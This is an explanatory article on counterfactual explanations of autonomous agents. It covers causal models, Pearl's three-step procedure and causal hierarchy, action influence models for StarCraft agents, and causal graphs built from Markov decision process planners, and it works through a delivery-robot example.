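# Counterfactual explanations of autonomous agents, and keeping their causal models up to date

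## What it means to explain an agent's action by a counterfactual

A counterfactual explanation of an autonomous agent states what the agent would have done, or how its task would have turned out, had something been different. For example, a delivery robot that arrives late might report, "Had the short corridor been open, I would have taken it." Such explanations are part of explainable artificial intelligence, the field that tries to make the behaviour of automated systems intelligible to people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) traces the idea behind them to David Hume in 1748 and, in its modern form, to David Lewis, who in 1973 described a cause as something that makes a difference from what would have happened without it.

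### Agents, policies and trajectories

In this literature, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings, acts on them, and observes again. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses an action from what it observes. Many of the agents that people want explained acquired their policy through reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its choices to collect as much reward as possible over time. A policy may specify a single action for each situation, but *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) also allows policies that give a probability to each available action. When a neural network implements the policy, people need explanations because nobody can read the rule off the network's weights.

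In a task with several steps, each action changes what the agent will face next. Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, write this loop as four equations. The state of the world depends on its previous state and the agent's last action; the observation depends on the state of the world; the agent's memory depends on its previous memory and the new observation; and the action depends on the memory. Every equation also includes a random seed, which stands for all the chance in the run. The sequence of states and actions in one run is called a trajectory. If the seed is held fixed, the run replays identically, so an experimenter can return to, say, the second step, change the state, and let the run continue. The new trajectory matches the original before the change, and all later differences result from it.

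### Three requests

"Explain yourself" can mean several things, and people who put the question to an agent often want one of them in particular.

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) explain why agents playing a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II act as they do. Each explanation follows the causal chain from an action to the reward it serves. One explanation is that the agent built a supply depot to have more supply depots, in order to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

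People may also want to know why an agent did not do something else. Miller (2021), in *Contrastive explanation*, draws on a large body of philosophy and psychology to argue that most why-questions implicitly have this form. People ask why P happened rather than Q, where P is the fact and Q, the foil, is usually what they had expected. The foil makes the answer shorter. Miller's example is a program that classifies arthropods by their features. An explanation of why it labelled a picture "bee" rather than "fly" can mention the four wings, since a fly has two, and leave out the six legs, which both have. One can give that answer without knowing every cause of the label "bee". Miller distinguishes this from the question of why the agent did P this time but Q last time. In that case both events happened, and the explanation has to find the difference between two actual situations, which may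 even involve versions of the same system before and after an update. In 2021 Miller knew of no work in explainable AI on questions of this second kind.

The remaining request is for a change that would make the agent act differently next time. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) shows that finding such a change differs from understanding a failure well enough to reproduce it. In its example, a self-driving car crashes on a track with numbered obstacles. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough by themselves to cause the same crash, so a developer who wants more examples of the failure can keep those three and vary the rest. But removing obstacle 3 alone doesn't prevent the crash, because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 are also enough to cause it. Removing 1 and 3 together changes the outcome.

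A counterfactual can also change the agent's action, policy or goal instead of its surroundings. *TalkToAgent* (2025), a system that uses a language model to answer users' questions about reinforcement-learning agents, separates questions about one action at one moment from questions about a different control strategy. For the latter, it generates code for a new policy and simulates it. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes earlier work on what the agent would have chosen if its situation or goal had been different, but focuses on which nearby actions would have led to a better result.

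An action has no single counterfactual explanation. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) list properties one might want from a method that produces counterfactuals, prove that no method can have certain combinations of them, and derive five fundamentally different types of counterfactual from the combinations that remain.

Most work on counterfactual explanations for agents is still at an early stage. Saulières reviews more than 250 papers on explaining reinforcement learning and reports that counterfactual methods are under-represented among them. According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026), researchers have so far applied such methods only in simplified environments such as grid worlds and Atari games. This is slightly overstated given the StarCraft agents of Madumal and colleagues, though their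 version of the game had just four actions and nine state variables.

### A causal model of a delivery robot

The corridor was closed, so no record of that day contains the event that the robot's claim describes. Checking the claim requires a causal model, which is a set of variables and an equation for each variable the model is meant to explain. Each equation gives its variable's value in terms of other variables. The delivery robot's model needs five variables, each with a value of 1 or 0.

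| Variable | What the value 1 stands for | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| C | the day's schedule includes cleaning | none: its value comes from outside |
| W | the warning lamp is on | W = C |
| O | the short corridor is open | O = 1 − C |
| R | the robot takes the short corridor | R = O |
| L | the parcel is late | L = 1 − R |

C is a background (or "exogenous") variable, meaning that something outside the model sets it. In richer models, background variables also represent chance. The equation R = O is the robot's policy, reduced to its one interesting decision, and the other equations describe the building and the delivery. Much of this framework comes from Halpern and Pearl, who in *Causes and Explanations* (2005) treat each equation as a distinct mechanism in the world that an outside action can change without changing the others.

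The equals sign assigns a value, as in a programming language. W = C means the lamp gets its value from the schedule, so unscrewing the bulb does not cancel the cleaning. A graph shows the direction of these dependencies, with an arrow from one variable to another wherever the second variable's equation contains the first. The robot's graph has an arrow from C to W, and a chain from C to O to R to L. It has no loops, so once C has a value, one can work out the others in order. The graph contains less information than the equations, because the arrow from C to O does not show whether cleaning closes the corridor or opens it.

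Suppose that Monday is a cleaning day. Then C = 1, and the equations give W = 1, O = 0, R = 0 and L = 1: lamp on, corridor closed, long way round, parcel late. The robot's statement is "had the corridor been open, I would have taken it." To evaluate it, set O to 1 by hand and strike out the equation O = 1 − C, leaving the rest alone. This is an intervention. The values are now C = 1, W = 1, O = 1, R = 1 and L = 0. The robot takes the short corridor, so its statement is true in this model, and the parcel arrives on time as well. (The calculation is this short because the value of C is known; where background values are unknown, one must first infer them from what happened.)

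When we suppose that the corridor had been open, the cleaning stays on the schedule and the lamp stays on, because the supposition is treated as an intervention. An intervention overrides the ordinary source of a variable's value, and its consequences run only forward along the arrows. Concluding that there would have been no cleaning that day is what philosophers call backtracking, reasoning from a supposed effect to its usual cause, and Lewis excluded it from judgments about what causes what. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of a gas grill. If someone sets the flame to low by some outside means, the meat cooks differently, but the knob stays where it was. Similarly, a caretaker might have propped the corridor door open on Monday, but the model doesn't need to represent how it was opened.

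Setting the lamp's variable, W, to 0 changes nothing else, so the corridor stays closed and the parcel is still late. But the lamp is on every day the robot is late and off every day it is on time, so someone with only the robot's log might well blame the lamp.

### But-for causes, and causes of one event

The lamp failed what lawyers call the but-for test. An event is a but-for cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have occurred without it. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) puts this in terms of a causal model. The event X = x is a but-for cause of an outcome if both actually happened and setting X to some other value x′, with the background variables unchanged, makes the outcome false.

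The cleaning (C = 1), the closed corridor (O = 0) and the robot's choice of route (R = 0) are all but-for causes of the late parcel on Monday. Which one belongs in the explanation depends on the request. A recipient who asks why the robot did not take its usual route wants to know about the closed corridor, while the cleaning schedule is more useful to a building manager who wants parcels to arrive on time. The robot's route is less helpful to cite. Setting R to 1 while O stays at 0 gives L = 0 only because the model has no variable for what happens to a robot that drives into a closed corridor. In Halpern and Pearl's framework, every causal claim is relative to a model, so one event may count as a cause of another in one model but not in a closely related one. They consider this an advantage because it shifts the argument to which model better represents the situation.

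The but-for test is also well known to fail in cases of preemption. Suppose Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle, so her throw is not a but-for cause, although nearly everyone would say that she broke it. Halpern and Pearl's definitions of actual cause extend the but-for test largely to handle such cases.

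All of these are claims about a single past event. "Closing the short corridor makes parcels late", by contrast, describes a general tendency, which holds even on a Tuesday when there is no cleaning and the parcel arrives on time. Philosophers call causation in a single event actual causation (or token causation) and the general tendency type causation. In *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) choose actual causation for explaining crashes because the failures that matter are specific and often rare, whereas statistical models of general tendencies are useful for prediction.

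A causal model still connects the two kinds of claim. Its equations hold general knowledge, and the values of its background variables describe the particular day. Together they imply what caused what that day. Answering a request about next time requires the equations again, because the background variables may then have other values.

### Three meanings of "simple"

An explanation is Boolean if its causes and its outcome each have two possible values, such as present or absent, open or closed, late or on time. The robot's explanation is Boolean, but the gas grill's is not, because "had the flame been low, the meat would have been rare" needs more than two levels of flame and of cooking. L is too coarse if the parcel's recipient cares whether it was two minutes or two hours late.

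People tend to call Boolean explanations "simple", but they use the word for three different properties, each of which can occur without the others. The variables may have only two values. The model may be flat, meaning that every candidate cause acts directly on the outcome with no variables in between. Or a single event may be a but-for cause, meaning that changing it alone would have changed the outcome. These properties are easy to confuse because one model can have more than one of them. The car-crash model of Elimelech and colleagues, for example, has two-valued variables and is flat (they write "binary" and "depth-2", and define the terms separately).

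| Case | Two-valued variables | Flat model | A single event is a but-for cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery robot | yes | no | yes |
| Arthropod classifier, from Miller | no | yes | yes |
| Gas grill, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy | no | no | yes |
| Two arsonists, from Elimelech and colleagues | yes | yes | no |
| Suzy and Billy, from Halpern | yes | no | no |

Two arsonists each drop a match in a forest, and either match is enough to burn it down. The model has only two yes-or-no causes and one yes-or-no outcome, yet neither match passes the but-for test, because the forest would have burned without it. Suzy and Billy's model also has only yes-or-no variables, but a version with just the two throws and the bottle treats the children exactly alike. Halpern and Pearl tell them apart by adding intermediate variables for whose rock actually hits. A model may therefore need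 intermediate steps even when all its variables are yes-or-no, and an agent's multi-step task has many such steps.

The robot's one sentence about the corridor leaves three questions open. Why does checking it require a causal model, even if the robot has a complete log of what it saw and did? When is a yes-or-no account good enough for a task of many steps, and when does it mislead? What should happen to the model when the world changes? If the cleaners start leaving the short corridor open while they work, O = 1 − C becomes false. If an engineer reprograms the robot to avoid wet floors, R = O may also become false, and the robot could keep giving the same explanation after it stopped being true.

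## Why a counterfactual answer needs a causal model

The delivery robot's claim about Monday was quick to check because the value of C, the cleaning schedule, was known. Usually some background values are unknown, so one first has to work them out from what happened, and then suppose something different.

### Infer, intervene, recompute

The full procedure has three steps, which *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023) credits to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Karimi (2026) uses the steps' customary names in *Position*.

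1. Abduction: infer the background variables from the facts of the case.
2. Action: apply the intervention.
3. Prediction: keep the background values from the first step and recompute everything else.

Suppose nobody saved Monday's cleaning schedule, and the robot's log has a single entry, R = 0, meaning that the robot went the long way round. The first step is to work out C from this entry. Since R = O, the corridor was closed (O = 0), and since O = 1 − C, it was a cleaning day (C = 1). The other two steps are the same as before, and setting O to 1 again gives R = 1 and L = 0. The first step runs against the arrows, from the route back to the schedule, which is legitimate because it concerns what really happened on Monday. The supposition that the corridor was open comes in only at the second step.

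The robot's equations leave only one value for C. In a model with more randomness, several background values may fit the facts, and the first step then gives each a probability. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, work through an invented medical case. A quarter of the patients are naturally resistant to a disease. If given a certain drug, all the resistant patients survive and all the others die. Without it, 70% of the resistant patients and 30% of the others survive. Physicians give the drug mainly to patients with high blood pressure, a symptom that only resistant patients show.

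Only resistant patients survive on the drug, so the first step in working out how many of the patients who died untreated it would have saved is to find how many of them were resistant. Patients who died untreated make up 48.3% of the population, and resistant patients who died untreated make up 1.05% of the population, so the drug would have saved about 2% of those who died untreated. Skipping the first step and calculating how many would survive if everybody took the drug gives 25%, which is correct for the population but far too high for this group.

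### Why prediction is not enough

On every day in the robot's log, R = 1 − W, so the warning lamp is enough to forecast the route. But the counterfactual "had the lamp been off, the robot would have taken the short corridor" is false, because setting W to 0 leaves the corridor closed and R at 0. The lamp and the route are correlated only because the cleaning schedule controls both.

Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate the same point with two dice, of which an observer learns only the sum and the difference. If the sum is 2, both dice show 1, so the difference must be 0. But if somebody reports a sum of 2 regardless of what the dice show, the probability that the difference is 0 remains one in six. In their medical example, 74% of the patients who took a drug survived, against 32% of those who did not. Yet giving the drug to everybody would lower survival to 25%, from the 40% expected if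 nobody took it. The drug looks good in the records because the physicians chose patients whom it helps.

Suppose an analyst wants to explain the robot without seeing its program. She fits a predictor to the log, with C, W and O as inputs and the route as output. Three yes-or-no inputs have eight combinations, but the log contains only two of them, one for cleaning days and one for all other days. Any function that gets those two right fits the log perfectly. There are 64 such functions, since the output for each of the other six combinations can be 0 or 1. They include "take the short corridor if it is open" and "take the short corridor if the lamp is off", and the log gives no reason to prefer the first.

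Many explanation methods work by perturbation, changing a predictor's inputs and recording how its output changes. LIME, one of the best known, uses these changes to fit a simple approximation of the predictor around a single case. If the analyst's predictor is the lamp rule, switching W to 0 for Monday flips the output, and the method gives the lamp as the explanation. This is correct about the predictor, but the perturbed input describes a cleaning day with a closed corridor and a dark lamp. The log contains no such day, so it does not constrain the predictor's output for that input.

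Perturbing the inputs to the robot's actual policy would rule out the lamp as a cause of the route, since R = O doesn't depend on W. It would also rule out the cleaning, because changing C while O stays at 0 leaves the route the same. Yet cancelling the cleaning would have opened the corridor and changed the route. To find that out, the analyst needs the equation O = 1 − C, which describes the building and is not in the robot's program.

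Researchers first proposed counterfactual explanations of predictors for document classifiers, to find the words whose removal would stop a classifier from labelling a website as adult content. *From What Ifs to Insights* (Shmueli, Martens and colleagues, 2025) points out that such explanations rest on correlations in the training data, which are not guaranteed to match causes in the world. The explanations can therefore recommend changes that achieve nothing, such as unscrewing the bulb in the robot's building.

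Sometimes people want to explain the predictor itself, and then a strange counterfactual is useful. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes a method that altered a photograph until a classifier changed its label from "not smiling" to "smiling". The altered photograph had the same mouth but a more opaque watermark, which suggests that the classifier was using the watermark.

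An agent can depend on the wrong feature in the same way. Déletang and colleagues trained one agent in T-shaped mazes where a reward pill always lay to the left when the floor was sand and to the right when it was grass. They trained a second agent on all four combinations of floor and pill position. In mazes like the first agent's, both agents went to the pill at least 98.7% of the time, so watching them revealed no difference. When the researchers then moved the pill independently of the floor, the second agent still reached it 99.6% of the time, but the first kept choosing its direction by the floor and reached the pill about half the time. Likewise, a delivery robot with the policy R = 1 − W would leave the same log as the one with R = O, but "had the corridor been open, I would have taken it" would be false of it. To tell the two robots apart, someone has to interfere with the lamp or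 the corridor, or read the program.

The lamp counterfactual is true on a backtracking reading, which infers from the dark lamp that there was no cleaning. *A New Approach to Backtracking Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) belongs to a line of work that builds explanations this way, changing the background variables and leaving every equation unchanged. For the robot, W = 0 requires C = 0, which gives R = 1. People can reasonably disagree about which reading suits a given question, but the backtracking answer also depends on the causal model, because it uses the equations for the lamp, the corridor and the route.

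### Why experiments are not enough either

Flicking the switch once shows whether the lamp steers the robot. Now suppose the robot comes every evening to two storeroom doors, numbered 0 and 1, and has time to try only one. Let A be the number of the door it tries, and let Y be 1 if that door opens and 0 otherwise. Each night an unseen flip of a fair coin, U, sets the locks in one of two possible ways. It might lock or unlock both doors together, so Y = U. Or it might determine which one of the two is unlocked, so Y = U xor A, where "xor" gives 1 if the two values differ and 0 otherwise.

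| Coin | Doors if Y = U | Doors if Y = U xor A |
|---|---|---|
| U = 0 | both locked | only door 1 open |
| U = 1 | both open | only door 0 open |

Under both arrangements, each door is open on half of all nights, so an experimenter could send the robot to a randomly chosen door every evening for ten years without getting any evidence for one arrangement over the other.

One evening the robot tries door 1 and it opens, so A = 1 and Y = 1. Whether door 0 would also have opened depends on the model. If Y = U, the first step gives U = 1, and setting A to 0 leaves Y at 1, so door 0 would have opened. If Y = U xor A, the first step gives U = 0, and setting A to 0 makes Y equal to 0, so door 0 would have stayed shut. The two models agree on every experiment but give opposite answers about this evening. Bareinboim and colleagues give a similar example of a patient who took a treatment and died,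 where half of all patients recover with or without it. In one model the patient would have died anyway, and in the other the patient would have lived without the treatment, so the treatment is to blame.

The difference does not matter for a question about tomorrow, because either door has an even chance of being open, and anyone planning the robot's next round can ignore how the locks work. It causes trouble only when somebody asks about a particular past evening, as people who want an action or a failure explained usually do. The practical reason for the trouble, according to *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), is that nobody can rerun an experiment on people who took a drug to see how they would have fared without it.

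Bareinboim and colleagues prove that the coin example is typical. They sort causal questions into the three layers of Pearl's causal hierarchy. The first layer concerns observations, such as how often parcels are late when the lamp is on. The second concerns the effects of interventions. The third concerns what would have happened in a case whose actual outcome is already known. Complete knowledge of a higher layer determines the answers in the layers below it. But their causal hierarchy theorem states that, for almost every causal model, complete knowledge of one layer does not determine the answer to every question in the layer above. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth probability distribution over models has zero probability of being an exception.

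The proof about experiments works by altering a model so that only its counterfactuals change. It takes two settings of the background variables that lead to different responses and swaps those responses with some small probability, in a way that cancels out in every experiment. In the medical case, a probability of 0.005 moves from each of two kinds of patient to two new kinds. Every observation and experiment comes out as before, but the probability that a patient would survive both with and without high blood pressure rises by 0.005.

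A further assumption can bridge the gap left by the theorem. For example, anyone who assumes that the coin sets both locks alike can answer the question about door 0. But *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) shows that any assumption that would generally let people infer counterfactual probabilities from experimental ones is statistically unverifiable, meaning that no amount of data can confirm it. Knowing the order in which the variables take their values does not help. Support for the assumption has to come from something other than data on how often the doors open, such as knowledge of how the lock works. A locksmith who opens the mechanism and sees one bolt running through both doors has good grounds for Y = U.

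Where no such knowledge is available, *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) proposes separating the parts of a model that experiments can test from the counterfactual part, which it treats as an arbitrary choice for the analyst to make openly. (For tasks with chance, one common choice is the Gumbel-max model, a standard rule for carrying luck over from the actual case to the supposed one.)

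### When the problem disappears

The storeroom puzzle would not arise if the robot could try the other door before the locks changed, because it would then observe both doors' outcomes for the same coin toss. With a deterministic simulator, an analyst can do the equivalent for a whole task by replaying the run with one change. Déletang and colleagues call the results empirically grounded counterfactuals.

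Rerunning a simulator works because the simulator is a causal model written as a program. If the agent exists only in software and the analyst reruns that same software, the analyst needs nothing more. For a robot in a real building, the rerun shows only what would have happened in the simulated building. Two programmers could write simulators of the storeroom, one with Y = U and the other with Y = U xor A. Both would match ten years of records, but their reruns would give different answers about door 0.

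The problem also disappears when the outcome doesn't depend on chance. The robot's route depends only on the corridor, so an experimenter who opens and closes the corridor and watches the robot learns the whole equation R = O, which also applies to Monday. Bareinboim and colleagues mention deterministic relationships as an exceptional case in which experiments may determine the counterfactuals.

Even when chance affects outcomes, records and experiments together can determine some counterfactual quantities but not others, as the medical case shows. If everybody in a trial took the drug, 25% would survive. According to the records, 29% of patients ordinarily take the drug and 74% of those survive, which accounts for 21.5 of the 25 percentage points. The other 3.5 points must come from the 71% who ordinarily go untreated, so about 5% of the untreated would have survived on the drug. That calculation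 doesn't need the causal model's equations. But these figures don't determine how many of the untreated patients *who died* would have survived on the drug. That depends on how the 5% is split between those who died and those who lived, and the answer could be anything from 0 to about 7% of those who died. The earlier answer of 2% came from the equations. *Nested Counterfactual Identification from Arbitrary Surrogate Experiments* (2021) belongs to a growing literature on which combinations of records and experiments determine which counterfactual quantities.

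The hardest case is a single trajectory from an unfamiliar agent that nobody can rerun. Déletang and colleagues tested this with two identical rooms, each containing a red pill and a green pill. Only one room was open, and the agent took the red pill there. They wanted to know whether it would have done the same if the other room had been open instead. They trained two reference agents, one to prefer red pills and one to prefer green, and assumed that the unfamiliar agent was equally likely to be either type. Their model then gave a 99.2% probability that it would have taken the red pill in the other room too.

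That figure depends heavily on the choice of reference agents. An agent that liked red in one room and green in the other would have produced the same trajectory, but the analysis left such agents out. Déletang and colleagues accept this limitation, noting that counterfactuals of this kind cannot be verified empirically and are meaningless without a suitable reference population.

### Explaining without equations

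People explained one another's actions long before anyone wrote down a causal model, and they still do so without equations. For example, "She would have come if you had asked her" is a good explanation, though most people who say it could not name a background variable. So perhaps explaining an action doesn't require a causal model, and using one is only a specialist's method.

The usual reply is that such speakers rely on an implicit model. In *Climbing the Ladder*, Moruzzi argues this on philosophical grounds for both people and artificial agents. In her example, Bob took up basketball to lose weight and wonders whether he would have lost it without playing. He cannot go back and not play, so he has to draw on what he already believes about how exercise and weight are connected. Those beliefs must be stable enough to carry over to the imagined case, and separate enough that he can change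 one and keep the rest.

Part of this reply is clearly right, because the form of someone's causal knowledge matters little. Lorini, in *A Rule-Based Modal View of Causal Reasoning*, represents it as a list of logical rules, such as "Bob is in favour if and only if Mary is". The delivery robot's four equations would need 64 entries if written out as complete tables of values, but four short rules hold the same information. Lorini also proves that one can translate any finite set of rules into equations without changing which statements are true, as long as the variables are yes-or-no and the statements are about what must be so on causal grounds. Someone who knows the rules but no equations can therefore still have a causal model.

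A counterfactual answer doesn't require the whole causal model. According to *3 layer causal hierarchy*, one can compute counterfactuals from a full set of structural equations "or properties of such models". For example, a colleague who knows only that the robot uses the short corridor whenever it is open can vouch for the robot's statement about Monday without considering the lamp, the schedule or the parcel.

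However, the reply is empty unless it is possible to answer a counterfactual question without having an implicit model. One test is whether a person's answers are consistent. Someone who says that door 0 would have opened too, and also that exactly one door is unlocked each night, is not reasoning from a single model of the locks.

A stronger test compares the answers with the truth, so it needs a setting where the truth is known. In *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019), agents first intervened on a small artificial system, then had to say what its values would have been in the last trial if one of them had been different. The experimenters had stored the random numbers from that trial, so they knew the right answer. They also compared the agents with a program that had the true model and inferred the randomness exactly, and concluded that the agents reasoned counterfactually.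 This is decent evidence that training can produce something that works like a causal model without anyone specifying one. But it comes from small systems with known answers, and does not establish that a person or robot giving a fluent explanation has reasoned counterfactually.

Karimi makes a much stronger claim, that causal models are both sufficient and necessary for explainable AI. His sufficiency theorem assumes that there is one true causal model, without loops or hidden common causes, and it defines an accurate and complete answer as one that matches what this model gives. Sufficiency follows almost immediately from this definition, but someone who doubts that good explanations are reports from a causal model has no reason to accept it. The storeroom example better supports the narrower claim that counterfactuals need a model. Two people can agree on every record and every experiment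 and still disagree about door 0, so only a belief about how the locks work can settle the disagreement.

Such a belief may also be wrong. A caretaker who has watched the lamp for a year may sincerely say that the robot would have taken the short corridor if the lamp had been off. His implicit model is consistent and has predicted the route correctly every day. If he writes it down as R = 1 − W, a colleague can see which equation to test and test it by switching off the lamp on the next cleaning day.

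## How the causal model of an agent is built

The example stipulated the delivery robot's equations, but for a real agent somebody has to find them. Some equations describe the agent's surroundings, as O = 1 − C describes the building, and others describe how the agent chooses, as R = O does for the robot. Some methods model mainly the surroundings and others mainly the choice, and a method can answer only questions about the part it models.

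Researchers have built causal models of agents in four ways: drawing a graph by hand and fitting the equations to data, copying the equations from the agent's planning program, using a simulator in place of written equations, and learning the whole model from records or by querying the agent.

### A hand-drawn graph with fitted equations

The first method comes from Madumal and colleagues' work on StarCraft agents. A person draws a graph of the game's variables, such as the numbers of supply depots, barracks and friendly units, and labels each arrow with an action. Depots and barracks affect the number of friendly units only when the agent trains units, so the person labels those arrows with the training action. Each variable has a separate equation for each action that can change it. Madumal and colleagues call the result an action influence model.

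The equations are regressions, formulas that predict one variable from others, fitted to data from the agent's training. The program stores every step (the state, the action, the reward and the next state), later draws stored steps at random, and uses each one to adjust the equations for the action taken in it. Madumal and colleagues have a person specify which variables affect which, and leave the equations to the program, because they argue that the person's part is much easier than writing down how the whole game behaves.

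Suppose the agent has one supply depot and two barracks, and a viewer asks why it built a supply depot rather than barracks. The program composes its answer as follows.

1. It follows the arrows from the action taken to the reward. More depots allow more friendly units, which destroy more enemy units and buildings. If the chain is long, the program keeps its two ends and drops the middle.
2. It uses the equations to work out a situation in which building barracks would have been the best choice, and follows the arrows from that action too. In this situation there are three depots.
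3. It compares the two cases and keeps what differs, which is one depot as against three.
4. It fills in a sentence template: building a depot is more desirable, to have more depots, because the goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

The counterfactual behind this answer is "had there been three depots, the agent would have built barracks", although the finished sentence omits the number of depots.

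It's less clear that the counterfactual is true of the agent. The equations describe what each action does to the game, not how the agent chooses. To infer a choice from those effects, the method assumes that the agent does whatever is best according to the model. This assumption can lead to wrong explanations. For example, the maze agent of Déletang and colleagues followed the floor instead of the pill, but a method that assumes good choices would explain its turns as attempts to reach the pill.

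Madumal and colleagues tested how well their models predicted the agent's next action in six standard tasks. With linear equations, the predictions were right 94.7% of the time in StarCraft and 83.8% in balancing a pole on a cart, where guessing between the two actions would be right about half the time. Accuracy was between 68% and 70% in three other tasks and lowest, at 56.9%, for a two-legged walker, whose continuous movements the model cannot represent well. These figures are decent, but accurate prediction doesn't show that a model has the causes right, since the rule that the robot follows the warning lamp would have scored 100% on the robot's log.

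They also ran a study with 120 people in four equal groups. One group read explanations from the action influence model, and another read a more detailed version. A third read explanations that named only a relevant variable the action was likely to increase, and the fourth got no explanations. Everyone watched five clips of the game, then predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips. They scored two points for a right answer, one for "I don't know" and none for a wrong answer.

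| Explanations | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Action influence model | 10.90 |
| Action influence model, more detailed | 10.20 |
| Relevant variable only | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

Answering "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, so people without explanations had learned very little. The group with the ordinary causal explanations did significantly better than both the group without explanations and the relevant-variable group. The group with the detailed version did not, perhaps because the extra detail hindered them.

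The ratings of explanation quality were more mixed. People rated the causal explanations higher than the relevant-variable ones for completeness, sufficient detail and satisfaction, but did not report understanding the agent significantly better. Trust did not improve significantly on any of the four scales. Madumal and colleagues remark that the agent may not have been a trustworthy player, so this result need not count against the explanations.

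Better prediction is good evidence that people learned something about the agent's habits from the explanations, but it doesn't show that any particular "why not" answer was true. To check the answer about barracks, an experimenter would have to give the agent three depots and watch what it builds.

Madumal and colleagues say that a weakness of their approach is that it needs a ready-made graph. They have since extended the approach to explanations that follow chains of later events. Other researchers have tried to do without the hand-drawn graph or without fitted equations.

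### The planner's own calculation

Someone building a causal model of a planning agent can copy the equations from the agent's program instead of estimating them, because the program already contains the quantities on which the agent bases its choices. Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues introduced this approach in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2022) and developed it further in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making* (2025).

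Their agents plan with a Markov decision process. This is a description of a task in which the agent always knows the current state but can't be sure what its actions will lead to, and in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. It consists of:

- a set of states s, each a combination of state factors such as the robot's position and whether the corridor is open;
- a set of actions a;
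- transition probabilities T(s, a, s′), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- rewards r(s, a, s′) for each such step (the literature writes R, which here already stands for the robot's route);
- a probability for each possible starting state;
- a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

From these the planner works out the value V(s) of each state, which is the total discounted reward it can expect from there if it always chooses well:

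V(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

The agent then takes the action with the largest sum. Nashed and colleagues build two causal models from this description, each for a different kind of question.

**The state-factor graph** has three layers. The first has an equation for each factor that gives its current value. The second has a yes-or-no variable for each state, which is true when all the factors have that state's values. The third has a yes-or-no variable for each pair of state and action, which is true when the agent is in that state and its policy assigns that action to it. None of the layers represents the rewards or probabilities. The model works like a lookup table, in which changing a factor gives a new state and the policy's action for that state. It is exact for any policy, good or bad, as long as the states are discrete.

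For the delivery robot, this graph shows that an open corridor would have changed the route and a dark lamp would not. But it only models how the factors affect the robot's choice, not how they affect each other. The equation O = 1 − C is missing, so the graph can't show that cancelling the cleaning would have opened the corridor.

**The value graph** is for questions about the agent's aims and its assumptions about the world. Its variables are the rewards, the transition probabilities, the values and the chosen actions, and its equations are the planner's own. Only γ stays in the background. (The equation that Nashed and colleagues print for choosing an action compares only the values of the next states. That picks the right action only if the actions have the same expected immediate reward, so the example below uses the full sum.)

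Suppose the delivery robot is at the junction and the short corridor is open. Its program assigns a reward of 10 for delivering a parcel on time, 6 for delivering it late, and 0 for getting stuck. It also sets the probability of getting through the short corridor at 0.9. The long way always works but makes the parcel late. The task ends after this one choice, so no later values need to be added.

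| Change to the program | Short corridor | Long way | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 6 | short |
| chance of getting through is 0.5 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 6 | long |
| reward for a late parcel is 9.5 | 9 | 9.5 | long |
| reward for a parcel on time is 8 | 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 | 6 | short |

So "I took the short corridor because I usually get through" is a good explanation, since the robot would have gone the other way if the probability in its program had been 0.5. The explanation doesn't depend on how often people really block the corridor, so it would be just as true of a robot whose estimate was badly wrong.

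Real tasks have more than one step, so the value equation tends to produce loops. If the robot can go from the junction to the hall and back, the value of each place depends on the value of the other. Nashed and colleagues remove the loops by copying each state for each step of the task. The value of the junction with three steps left depends on the value of the hall with two steps left, and so on to the end of the task. The copies form layers, and influence runs only from the later steps to the present choice.

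They prove that, for a task with a fixed maximum number of steps (a finite horizon), this layered graph preserves all the cause-effect relationships in the calculation that selects the action. The search for causes is then exact too, except that continuous quantities such as probabilities must first be rounded to a finite list of values. For tasks without a fixed end, they cut the graph off after a chosen number of steps and delete the arrows that would break the layers, which makes the model approximate.

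The value graph also belongs to one state. When the agent moves, the program builds a new graph, because different rewards and transitions now lie ahead. The new graph comes from the same decision process, so moving on doesn't correct anything. If the cleaners start leaving the corridor open and nobody changes the planner's numbers, every later graph will contain the old ones. (Revising a model after such a change is a separate problem.)

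Nashed and colleagues find causes in these graphs with a procedure called MeanRESP. It changes a candidate set of variables, sometimes along with others that would not affect the action if changed on their own, and checks whether the action changes. A candidate scores higher if it needs fewer accompanying changes and if more of its alternative values change the action.

In one demonstration, a robot on a grid can head for several goals but may break down on the way unless it gets a repair. When repairs carried a small penalty, the rewards at goals 1 and 3 both caused the robot to turn left. When the designers rewarded repairs instead, only the reward at goal 3 was a cause. The reward at goal 1 no longer made a difference because the robot planned to collect repair rewards repeatedly and would never have reached that goal. An engineer who noticed that goal 1 was missing from the explanation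 would have reason to suspect that the rewards were badly chosen.

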